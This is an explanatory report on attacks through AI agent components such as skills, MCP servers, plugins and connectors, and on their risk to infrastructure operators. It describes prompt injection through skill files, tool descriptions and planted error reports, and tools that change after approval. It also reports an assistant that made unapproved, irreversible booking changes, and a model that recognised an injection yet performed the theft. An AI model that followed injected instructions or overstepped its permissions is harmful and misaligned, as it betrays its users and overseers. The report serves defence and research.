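# Attacks on AI agent components and the risk to national infrastructure

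## What are agent components, and what counts as national infrastructure?

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks by calling software tools, often with its user's permissions. People use agents to write code, manage files, browse the web and handle email. Most agents rely on agent components, which are added parts such as skills, plugins, tool servers, connectors and software libraries. Outside developers write many of these parts, and users can install them from public registries.

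Attackers have begun to compromise these components. Someone who controls a component may gain access to whatever the agent can reach, including credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a system). This is a kind of supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a service they already trust. Organisations that run water, power and other essential services have started to use agents. Whether a compromised component could cause one of these services to fail depends on how agents work, what permissions they hold, and how well operators separate the systems that control their machinery from their office networks.

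### How a request travels through an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists the parts of an agent as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026), written for the security company HiddenLayer, points out that an agent is in most respects an ordinary software package. The difference is that the model infers most of what to do from the request, the context and the descriptions of the tools available to it, instead of following logic that developers wrote in advance.

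Take the planning of an international trip, the example in the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency. The request goes through five steps:

1. The user types a sentence asking for an itinerary. The application sends it to the model along with a list of tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description in ordinary language and the form its inputs must take.
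2. The model infers that it needs, say, visa rules, and selects a tool. Its output at this point is a short structured request containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it.
3. A client library, the layer of code between the model and outside services, turns the request into a standard message and sends it to a tool server.
4. The server matches the message to a tool, and the tool acts. It looks up the visa rules or searches for flights. A tool with more power could book a seat.
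5. The result travels back along the same path, and the application adds it to the conversation. The model processes it, then either requests another tool or writes an answer for the user.

One request can go round this loop many times. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. Ordinary software runs the tools, either on the customer's machines or on the model developer's. The model receives a tool's description and result but never its code, so it cannot inspect the tool to confirm that the description is true.

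The result also arrives as text, in the same conversation as the user's instructions. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that agents typically take in tool output with no explicit mark of how far to trust it. This allows prompt injection, in which an agent follows text as an instruction when it should only read it as data.

A person may be able to step in before a tool acts, but this is not guaranteed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic popularised from November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. It adds that a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. It leaves the design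 of any approval screen to the application's developers.

### The main kinds of component

Product names vary, and vendors use some of these terms loosely. The table lists each term's usual meaning and the access that kind of component usually has.

| Component | What it is | What it can typically read, run or change |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task | Steers what the agent does; any scripts run where the agent runs |
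| Plugin or extension | A package that adds features to an agent or to the program around it, and may carry skills inside it | Whatever the surrounding program allows; in a code editor, often the whole codebase |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools to agents through MCP | The inputs the agent sends, plus the files, databases or services behind its tools |
| Connector | A stored authorisation that lets an agent use another service, such as email or a customer database | The records the authorisation covers, often with the right to edit or send |
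| Integration library | Code that developers build into an application to join it to models and tools | Much of what the application handles, commonly including requests, replies and access keys |
| Marketplace | A public registry from which users or agents install components | Usually nothing on the user's machine directly, but it supplies the copy that the user installs |

Skills are the newest of these. Anthropic introduced the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025, and OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot soon adopted it. The central file of a skill is plain text, but it can include instructions for the agent to run commands, so its wording matters as much as any code in the folder. According to Anthropic, Claude automatically uses any available skill that seems relevant, so a skill installed for one job can also be used in a later one. Anthropic warns that malicious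 skills may direct Claude to send data out or take actions the user did not intend.

The largest marketplaces are lightly policed. ClawHub, the official registry for OpenClaw, a popular agent that first appeared in November 2025, held more than 70,000 skills in June 2026, according to Janus and Simpson. They report that anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub can publish a skill, and that skills carry no cryptographic signature to show who made them or whether someone has altered them.

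MCP servers work with a wider range of products. Anthropic names ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the protocol's adopters, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. A server can be a remote service or a program on the user's computer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* cautions that a local server may have direct access to the user's system.

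According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025), a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The application that connects the servers is responsible for keeping them apart. This separation gives limited protection because the agent works with all the servers at once. If one server reads private files, another fetches web pages written by strangers, and a third sends messages, private data can leak through the combination even though each server looks harmless alone. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog concludes that risk must be judged for the whole session rather than for each server separately.

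Integration libraries get less attention, perhaps because users never see them. A developer chooses these libraries and builds them into the application, along with any other libraries they need, so even a user who installs no skills or plugins depends on this code.

### Why components inherit permissions

Components often have no permissions of their own. Unless a developer has arranged otherwise, a script inside a skill runs with the permissions of the user who started the agent, because operating systems treat most programs that way. A connector presents a token that the user granted, and the service receiving it handles the request as if it came from the user.

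Overly broad access makes this worse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The NSA describes a real case in which a user who connects the MCP server for GitHub grants it blanket access, and its tools may then read and write across public and private code repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private material into a public repository without the user's knowledge.

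The six agencies also describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attack takes longer to discover because the records show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

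Developers can change this default. MCP allows a server to offer only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, and a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) can keep a skill away from most files and network addresses. Janus and Simpson recommend sandboxing but concede that a skill can still mislead an agent from within the sandbox. Narrow permissions also make an agent less convenient to use, and convenience is why the imaginary purchasing agent had such wide access.

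### National infrastructure, offices and control systems

National infrastructure means the systems behind essential services such as energy, water, transport, health, finance and government. Governments usually define it by sector. The United States counts 16 sectors, according to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), an account of a workshop at Georgetown University. Finance, energy and water alone contain thousands of organisations, with very different budgets and skills. We therefore learn little from a breach at a company in one of these sectors until we know which of its systems the attacker entered.

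The most important distinction within each operator is between information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT consists of the office and cloud systems that handle email, billing, customer records, software development and planning. OT consists of the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical processes. The components in the table are usually part of IT, on a developer's laptop, in a cloud account or behind an office assistant.

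In a water treatment works, for example, the OT includes a sensor that measures chlorine in the water and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates equipment. The PLC continuously compares the reading with a target and adjusts the dosing pump without human intervention. Supervisory control software, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many PLCs, displays them in a control room and lets staff change a target or stop a pump. Engineers use separate workstations to alter the program inside a PLC. Viewing the control-room display only gives an attacker information about the plant, but changing targets or reprogramming a PLC can affect the water.

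Network segmentation separates these systems from the office network. The operator divides its network into zones and allows only chosen traffic between them. For example, the boundary might let readings pass from the works to the office for reports but block commands in the other direction. Complete separation is hard to maintain because engineers and equipment suppliers want remote access. Crichton and colleagues write that earlier advances in connectivity let operators monitor and run many systems remotely, but also gave attackers new ways in.

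Some sectors fit this description poorly. A bank's service consists largely of computer systems, so an attacker could disrupt payments without tampering with industrial equipment such as pumps or valves.

### Five stages from component to disruption

Between a bad component and a failed service lie five stages, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **An organisation installs a compromised component.** A malicious listing in a marketplace does not meet this test until a target has installed it.
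2. **The component serves the attacker.** It steals data or credentials, runs the attacker's code, or steers the agent.
3. **The attacker gains wider office or cloud access.** Stolen credentials, for instance, open further accounts and servers.
4. **The attacker reaches control systems.** This requires access to OT. Documents about OT on an office server are not enough.
5. **The attack disrupts an essential service.** Customers lose supply, or the service becomes unsafe or unreliable.

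Most intrusions that begin at stage one can be worthwhile to an attacker without reaching stage four, because credentials and company data are valuable in themselves. The stages also don't always happen in order. If attackers enter a pipeline company's office network and staff cannot tell how far they have gone, managers may shut the pipeline as a precaution, or because they can no longer bill for the fuel. The service then stops after stage three, although nobody has touched a controller. The result may be much the same for customers, but the incident is evidence about the company's dependence on its office systems, not about the strength of the barrier around its OT.

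### Three problems that are easy to confuse

The five stages describe attacks on agents through their components, where the attacker gets in through the victim's own agent or the software around it. This can happen even when the user has asked for something ordinary.

Attackers' use of AI as a tool is a separate problem from attacks on agent components. Participants in the workshop that Crichton and colleagues describe worried that AI would help attackers find new weaknesses, map complex infrastructure networks and hide their activity. Removing agent components from a victim's computers would not protect it from such attacks, because they don't depend on the victim using AI.

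Agents can also overstep with no attacker involved. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its goal in a way the user did not intend. Checking components for tampering would not have prevented this, because the agent was acting on the user's own request.

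Published categories often don't match these distinctions. Crichton and colleagues divide AI risk into malicious use and failures or vulnerabilities in deployed systems, so the second category includes both a poisoned plugin and an overzealous booking assistant. Chu's survey leaves out human misuse of AI, such as writing malware, but includes agents that exploit software weaknesses autonomously. It therefore cites both an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic and a flaw in a browser extension as confirmation that attackers exploit the weak points of agents. The espionage campaign seems to be better evidence of what attackers can do with their own agents. The problems can also overlap within one incident, such as when an attacker uses AI to write a malicious skill. Such a case belongs on the five-stage scale only if the installed skill helped the attacker get in.

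## How can a compromised component turn an agent against its user?

To benefit from a compromised component on a victim's computer, an attacker has to exploit something that the user, the agent or an outside service already trusts. Researchers have published five main ways to do this. Two of them, stolen credentials and hostile content passed on by an uncompromised tool, can work even when every installed component is genuine.

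### Hostile code inside a component

The simplest route for an attacker is to exploit the user's trust in a product name or publisher. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension for the code editor Cursor that carried the branding of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The extension left a persistent backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to log back in to the computer.

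Hostile code in a component runs like any other program, so an attack can work even if the model never reads the code. The attacker gains access to whatever the surrounding program can reach. According to the security company Snyk (2026), a skill installed for OpenClaw gets access to the command line, the user's files, credentials saved in settings, messaging accounts, and the memory the agent keeps between sessions.

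The same problem exists on npm and PyPI, the main public registries of JavaScript and Python packages, where attackers have published packages under names close to popular ones, acted as maintainers in bad faith, and hidden code in installation scripts. Snyk found counterparts to all three among skills. It argues that skills are worse because they get the agent's full permissions, while older packages run in isolation. This seems to overstate the contrast, since an ordinary package also runs with its user's permissions unless someone has sandboxed it. The bigger difference is probably that an agent often already has access to email, documents and company accounts.

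Users also get little information about what access a component needs. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes OpenClaw's marketplace as running on "install-and-run" trust, with no requirement for authors to declare what their skills will access. MCP servers do not have to state what access their own code requires either. A server that offers file search could also run unrelated commands, and Bhardwaj notes that the protocol has no mechanism to detect or prevent this.

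Uninstalling the component may not end the problem. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malware that altered the settings files of AI tools. Those files stay on the computer after the user removes the original package.

### Hostile instructions in a skill file or tool description

An attacker can also put hostile written instructions in a skill's documentation, without using any code. The user sees a skill with a plausible purpose and may never open the file behind it. The agent reads the file as guidance for the task, then uses its own tools to carry out the hostile part, such as sending a document to a stranger. The attacker thereby gains the use of the agent's permissions.

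Attackers can exploit tool descriptions in the same way. Chu warns that an agent cannot tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one, and that instructions hidden in the malicious server's tool descriptions can cause the agent to leak data. Because the model reads every available tool's description, a malicious description can influence the agent even when the user's request has nothing to do with that tool.

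According to Snyk, this has no equivalent in older package attacks, and scanners that look for suspicious code can miss it. Installation guides written to persuade developers to run a harmful program are a rough precedent. Those attacks worked only if a developer was fooled, whereas an agent may follow such a guide without anyone reading it.

Most of the malicious skills that Snyk confirmed combined hostile code with instructions that made the agent more willing to run the code. Chu points out that if an agent stores hostile text in its long-term memory, the text can also influence unrelated work weeks later.

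### Why a language model mixes up data and instructions

Prompt injection resembles an older flaw, SQL injection, but is harder to fix, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form that expects ordinary information, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the developer's command separate from the user's input, so the database never treats the input as a command.

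A language model does not separate instructions from data. It processes the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV asking the system to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model processes that sentence in the same way as the recruiter's instructions.

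Developers label each part of the text a model reads to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that these labels are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why. The researchers placed identical passages of web text inside different labels, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from a model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

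They next relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The models relied more on the style of the text than on its label. Across four models, the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages came from the user, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool.

This confusion appears to matter in practice, because attacks on agents succeeded more often when the probe registered the hostile command as the user's words. But the probes covered only four mid-sized models, and larger ones may behave differently.

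Researchers disagree about whether prompt injection can ever be fully prevented. David C thinks it may never be, because the technology has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar patterns, which leaves them open to unfamiliar ones, but they treat building a reliable internal boundary as an open research problem. The disagreement makes little difference to an organisation choosing components today, because neither labels nor training can yet guarantee that an agent won't treat data as instructions, as parameterised queries can for a database.

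### The confused deputy

The purchasing agent described earlier was a confused deputy, meaning that it had authority the attacker lacked and used it on the attacker's behalf. An office clerk with keys to every filing cabinet could make the same mistake after receiving a note forged in the manager's name, and the attacker would not need to steal the keys or break a lock.

In conventional software, developers can usually fix the flaw by making the deputy check on whose behalf it is acting. For an agent, that check depends on the model identifying where an instruction came from, which it does unreliably. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that a successful injection could be as harmful as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

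Chu's survey of 116 papers traces every attack it covers on the layer where agents use tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". Broadly, this means the agent treats outside material as if it had the user's authority. Chu classified the papers alone, so the claim that every attack has this cause deserves some caution.

Some of the five routes do not involve a confused deputy, because hostile code or a thief with a stolen token uses the user's permissions directly. A model that perfectly separated data from instructions would stop hostile skill text but not a backdoor in an editor extension.

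### A component that changes after approval

A review protects users only if the agent runs the version that was reviewed. In this attack, the agent loads something different under the approved component's name, so the user sees no change.

Snyk describes skills that fetch some of their instructions from a website each time they run. Whoever controls the website can change the skill's behaviour without touching the file that reviewers approved. An attacker can also take over the repository, the online store that holds a component's code. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, cites the company's earlier findings on such takeovers, which involved 925 skills already in use and affected 134,000 agents.

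The usual protection is pinning, in which a marketplace records a 40-character fingerprint of the code that reviewers examined, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. The Plugin4Shell flaw undermined pinning in four major coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but never verified that the installed code matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

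The victim did not have to click anything. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin already on a computer could become a hostile one. But the attacker first needed control of the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives three ways this could happen: the author turns dishonest, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. None of these requires the marketplace's operator to be dishonest.

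AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Their responses differed considerably. The table shows them as of 27 September, when Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June; the release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; the public list of changes mentions it, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
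| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google is retiring the product for most users |

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pinned version and stops if they differ. The lack of publicity was a bigger problem. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the public identifier that organisations use to track known flaws. A security team that relied on advisories and release notes could have left an old version of Claude Code in place without knowing it was vulnerable.

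Some of AIR's claims need qualifying. The company sells a marketplace and a filter for agent components, and it advertises that customers using them were unaffected. Its figure of "millions of agents" counts agents with the flaw, not known break-ins. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first AI-agent supply-chain vulnerability, which is true at most in a narrow sense. The ClawHavoc campaign had spread malicious skills through a marketplace months earlier, though it did not need to defeat pinning.

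Attackers have long taken over trusted packages on older registries and then issued harmful updates, and pinning was a response to that problem too. Plugin4Shell is surprising because four competing products left out the same check. Even an organisation that had reviewed and pinned its plugins would have been exposed.

### Stolen connector credentials

If an attacker copies a connector's token, the service will probably accept the copy. The attacker can then use the service from another computer without involving the agent. The user may see nothing unusual, or only a routine sign-in page.

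*The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents* (Oren and Edry, 2026) examines one form of this in laboratory research at Microsoft. Some programs ask users to sign in by entering a short code on a web page. In device code phishing, the attacker starts a sign-in and persuades the victim to approve it, which gives the attacker the resulting access. The paper uses GitHub Copilot's command-line agent as its example, but the technique applies to any program with this kind of sign-in, whether or not it uses AI.

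A flaw in the agent's own software can expose tokens as well. Bhardwaj describes one in OpenClaw, which its developers fixed on 30 January 2026. One click on a malicious link could give an attacker the token that controlled a user's agent, and the attacker could then run code through that agent. Bhardwaj does not count this as a supply-chain attack, because no one had tampered with a component, but cites it as evidence that an agent's powers are worth attacking.

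The attacker's gain from a stolen token depends on what the token covers and how long it remains valid. Attackers have commonly used malicious packages to steal credentials for years, but agents make this more rewarding by collecting authorisations for several services in one place. Deleting the malicious package is not enough to recover, because the token remains usable until it expires or someone cancels it.

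### Hostile content through an honest tool

In the last route, every component works as its developer intended. The attacker plants instructions where a legitimate tool will read them, such as on a web page, in a public forum or in an incoming message. When the user makes an ordinary request, the tool passes the instructions to the agent, which may follow them. Snyk stresses that the author of such a skill has done nothing wrong and that the user may have chosen a popular, well-reviewed product.

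The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack demonstrated by the security firm Tenet. Many developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their software. Tenet showed that an outsider could plant a false report and that coding agents could not distinguish it from a real one. If a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent would appear to start a normal repair while running the attacker's command. Tenet hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex this way in controlled tests.

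A single planted report could expose cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories. An attacker could use these to move on to the company's cloud servers and the systems that build and publish its software, which is stage three of the chain. Tenet also identified 2,388 exposed organisations, though these have not necessarily been attacked.

The risk grows when agents run without anyone watching each step. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covers research from the 2026 Black Hat security conference on automated workflows in the three vendors' own GitHub repositories. The researchers ran their own code on machines that the vendors managed and stole credentials. They also showed that an attacker could tamper with software that other people would later download. The vendors supplied similar default settings to customers,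 so organisations that adopted them could have the same weakness.

This route resembles a malicious email attachment, where a legitimate program opens a file from a stranger, and has little in common with older attacks on packages. Checking components before installation would not catch it, because the hostile text arrives later and is not part of any component. It also skips the first of the five stages, since the victim never installs anything compromised.

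### What a calendar skill could reach

In all five routes, the damage depends heavily on the agent's permissions. Suppose an office employee installs a calendar skill that finds free times and books meetings. The employee's agent runs on a laptop and has connectors for the calendar, email, team chat, shared documents and a customer database. The laptop also holds a saved key to the company's cloud account. The table compares what the skill could do with all of this access and with only the access its job requires.

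| System | Full inherited access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read, create, change and delete any event the employee can edit | See free and busy times; add events to the employee's own calendar |
| Laptop | Read and change files; run programs; alter the agent's memory | None beyond a sandbox |
| Email | Read and send messages | None |
| Team chat | Read and send messages | None |
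| Shared documents | Read and change files | None |
| Customer database | Read and edit records | None |
| Cloud account | Do anything the saved key allows | None |

The skill exposes seven systems if it inherits full access, but it can do its job equally well with access to only one, the employee's calendar. A hostile version with this narrow access could still fill the calendar with false meetings, but it could not read the customer records.

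The count of one exposed system is correct only if the limits apply to the agent as well as to the skill's scripts. If the employee leaves email connected while the agent uses the skill, hostile instructions in the skill file could get the agent to use email even though the skill itself has no email permission, so two systems would be exposed.

The number of systems is also a crude measure, because one cloud key might give access to dozens of servers. None of the seven is a control system, but if the laptop belonged to an engineer who used it to maintain a water treatment works remotely, full inherited access might add an eighth, an OT system.

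## How often do such attacks work in controlled tests?

In tests published between August 2025 and November 2026, attacks through agent components succeeded anywhere from almost never to almost always. The rate depends heavily on the model and on whether the attack requires the model to comply. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts they judged successful.

Most of these experiments start with the compromised component already installed and measure whether it does what the attacker wants, which is stage two of the chain. One instead tests scanners that might stop a malicious skill at stage one. The researchers used fake secrets and test servers, or only recorded what the agent tried to do. They did not enter any real company's network, and no test involved a plant's control systems, so the results don't cover stages four and five.

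### Hostile tool descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of hostile tool descriptions, *MCPTox*. They took the tools of 45 real MCP servers, added a tool with a poisoned description, and gave the agent an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the agent then used one of the server's legitimate tools to do something harmful, such as reading a private key or sending the user's email to the wrong address, even if the poisoned tool itself never ran.

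Across 1,348 cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest success rate, at 72.8%. More capable models were often more vulnerable. For example, turning on step-by-step reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3-8b raised its rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues think this is because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following hostile ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the agent had usually ignored the hostile text rather than recognised a threat.

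MCPTox recorded the calls that models produced but did not check whether any harm followed. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the tools for real and set up a server to receive stolen data. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models and 12 frameworks (a framework is the software around a model that turns it into an agent). Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but this figure combines three levels of evidence:

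- In 64.9% of the successful cases, the agent sent a call to the attacker's tool, with no confirmed contact beyond that.
- In 23.0%, the researchers confirmed contact with the attacker's server.
- In 12.1%, they confirmed that a secret had arrived there.

Confirmed theft therefore happened in only about 2.8% of all the cases.

Attack success rates varied far more between models than between frameworks. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. They succeeded in 8 of 530 cases against Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes called the text a prompt injection and then carried out the theft anyway. Nine of the 12 frameworks had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and an audit of all 12 frameworks' code found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions.

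### Hostile skill files

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested hostile instructions in skill files. It combined 23 skills with ordinary tasks and hostile instructions to make 202 test pairs, and ran them in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with models from late 2025.

Some of the instructions were plainly destructive, such as deleting the whole file system. In single runs, agents carried these out 8.5% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Other instructions depended on context. For instance, copying each finished document to an outside server could be theft or a company's normal backup. With no guidance about what the company allowed, agents carried out these instructions 41.0% to 79.0% of the time. The higher figures are less alarming than they look, because an agent without a policy can't know whether such a backup is legitimate.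 When the researchers added a warning that company policy forbade the action, the rates generally fell, but not to zero.

Context-dependent attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script (71.8%) than when it was in the skill's written instructions (53.8%). In many cases the model ran the script without reading it first.

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of 1,070 hostile skills on four frameworks and five models. Success rates ranged from 11.6% to 33.5%, compared with 0% for openly stated hostile instructions under strong defences. Part of this gap comes from different ways of counting success. The range includes harmful code that an agent wrote but did not run, and the share that actually ran was 2.3% to 27.1%. The 0% figure counts only executed attacks and comes from a single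 combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparable figure for the test skills in that combination is 2.3%.

### Tools that change after approval

In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Kan, Luo and colleagues tested attacks that, unlike those above, do not have to influence a model. They wrote harmless tools, such as one that tidies text, and installed them in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They then released an update that still did the tool's normal job but also did one of three harmful things: it sent a fake credential to a test server, placed an order that nobody had requested, or overwrote a research note. They counted an attack as successful only if there was independent evidence of the harm, such as a matching record on the server.

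The attack worked in 97.6% of tasks, and the agents completed the user's legitimate task in 95.9%. A user would usually have seen a correct answer and no sign of trouble.

The 97.6% rate is high because the tool's own code did the harm, and the model only had to use the tool normally. When Kan and colleagues instead used an update to put hostile instructions in the tool's description, which the model had to follow for the attack to work, the average rate was 20.2%. The 97.6% rate is therefore less useful than the finding that all seven frameworks let new code run under the old approval without a new security review. Unlike Plugin4Shell, this attack does not need a flaw in version pinning, because the framework openly accepts the update.

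The experiment used GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek models, so its results for Claude Code and Codex apply to those products' software, not to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. It also complicates the finding that frameworks hardly matter. With the same model, the hostile descriptions led to extra actions in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. The findings may differ because Shaikh and Montaruli mostly tested libraries for building agents, whereas Claude Code and OpenCode are finished products with built-in instructions to the model.

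### Can scanners catch malicious skills?

A good scanner could stop the attack before anyone installs the skill. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran nine scanning tools in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious skills with AI and kept only those whose harmful behaviour they could confirm in a sandbox. Another 703 came from real attacks. The table shows four of the results.

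| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | 98.4% | 937 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

The best scanner, Sentry's, caught about 98% of the malicious skills but also flagged 23% of the harmless ones. Suppose a marketplace had 10,000 skills, of which 100 were malicious. The scanner would catch about 98 of those and wrongly flag about 2,300 others. Someone would then have to check about 2,400 skills by hand, only about 4% of which would be malicious. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the harmless skills in the test were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, and Guo and colleagues relied on the marketplace's own screening to classify them as harmless.

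Most scanners had more trouble with malicious written instructions than with malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills that relied on code but 74.8% of those that relied on written instructions. The scanners' ranking also depended heavily on which skills were tested. On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, because most of them delivered conventional malware that it already recognises. An organisation that tested scanners only against past attacks could therefore choose one that misses most other kinds of attack.

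### Results on newer models

Every model tested in MCPTox is now out of date, including o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer releases have also replaced the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 models tested in Skill-Inject. Shaikh and Montaruli's work comes closest to retesting MCPTox. Its very low attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggest that some developers have made real progress against poisoned descriptions, though Nova Pro's rate of 49.7% shows that others have not.

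*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on long tasks in banking, law and consulting. The agents worked in shared folders of 115 to 328 files, where an attacker had planted hostile text or scripts. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 8%, followed by Sonnet 5 at 20%. But when the user asked the agent to run a script that the attacker had secretly supplied, the average attack success rate across models was 73%. These script attacks resemble a skill with hostile code more closely than a planted note does, although the test did not use marketplace components. Newer models seem to have become better at recognising hostile text than at inspecting code they have been told to run.

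Results for the GPT-6 generation are worse, although the setting was very different and the test did not involve a compromised component. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), coding agents controlled a robot arm, and attacks using hostile text in their surroundings succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. The samples were probably small, since those percentages fit nine or ten successes out of 11.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

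The figures of 36.5%, 22.9% and 97.6% may not be comparable, so they don't necessarily show that one attack is four times as effective as another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such conclusions often have no sound basis. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares patients' two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Both survival figures may be accurate, but they cover different periods.

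| Test | What counted as a success | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model produced a harmful call to a legitimate tool | 36.5% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | At minimum, the agent sent a call to the attacker's tool | 22.9% |
| Schmotz and colleagues, plainly destructive instructions | The agent carried out the instruction | 8.5% to 68.3% |
| Qu and colleagues | The agent wrote or ran the harmful code | 11.6% to 33.5% |
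| Kan and colleagues | Independent evidence confirmed the harm | 97.6% |

The attacker's knowledge and effort affect the success rate as much as the definition of success does. Schmotz and colleagues found that plainly destructive instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 18.3% of the time, and they warn that their attacks are simple. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that a stronger attack on GPT-5.2 reached 89% on 25 tasks from the same benchmark. When Wang and colleagues moved hostile texts written for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate dropped to nearly zero. A low rate may therefore mean only that the attack was badly suited to its target.

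The tests also differed in their settings, with some using an agent's defaults and others adding warnings, relaxing permissions or having the user authorise the risky step. In the tool-update study, when a framework required confirmation before using a tool, the test software always gave it. A real user might occasionally refuse, though they would have little reason to suspect a tool they already used.

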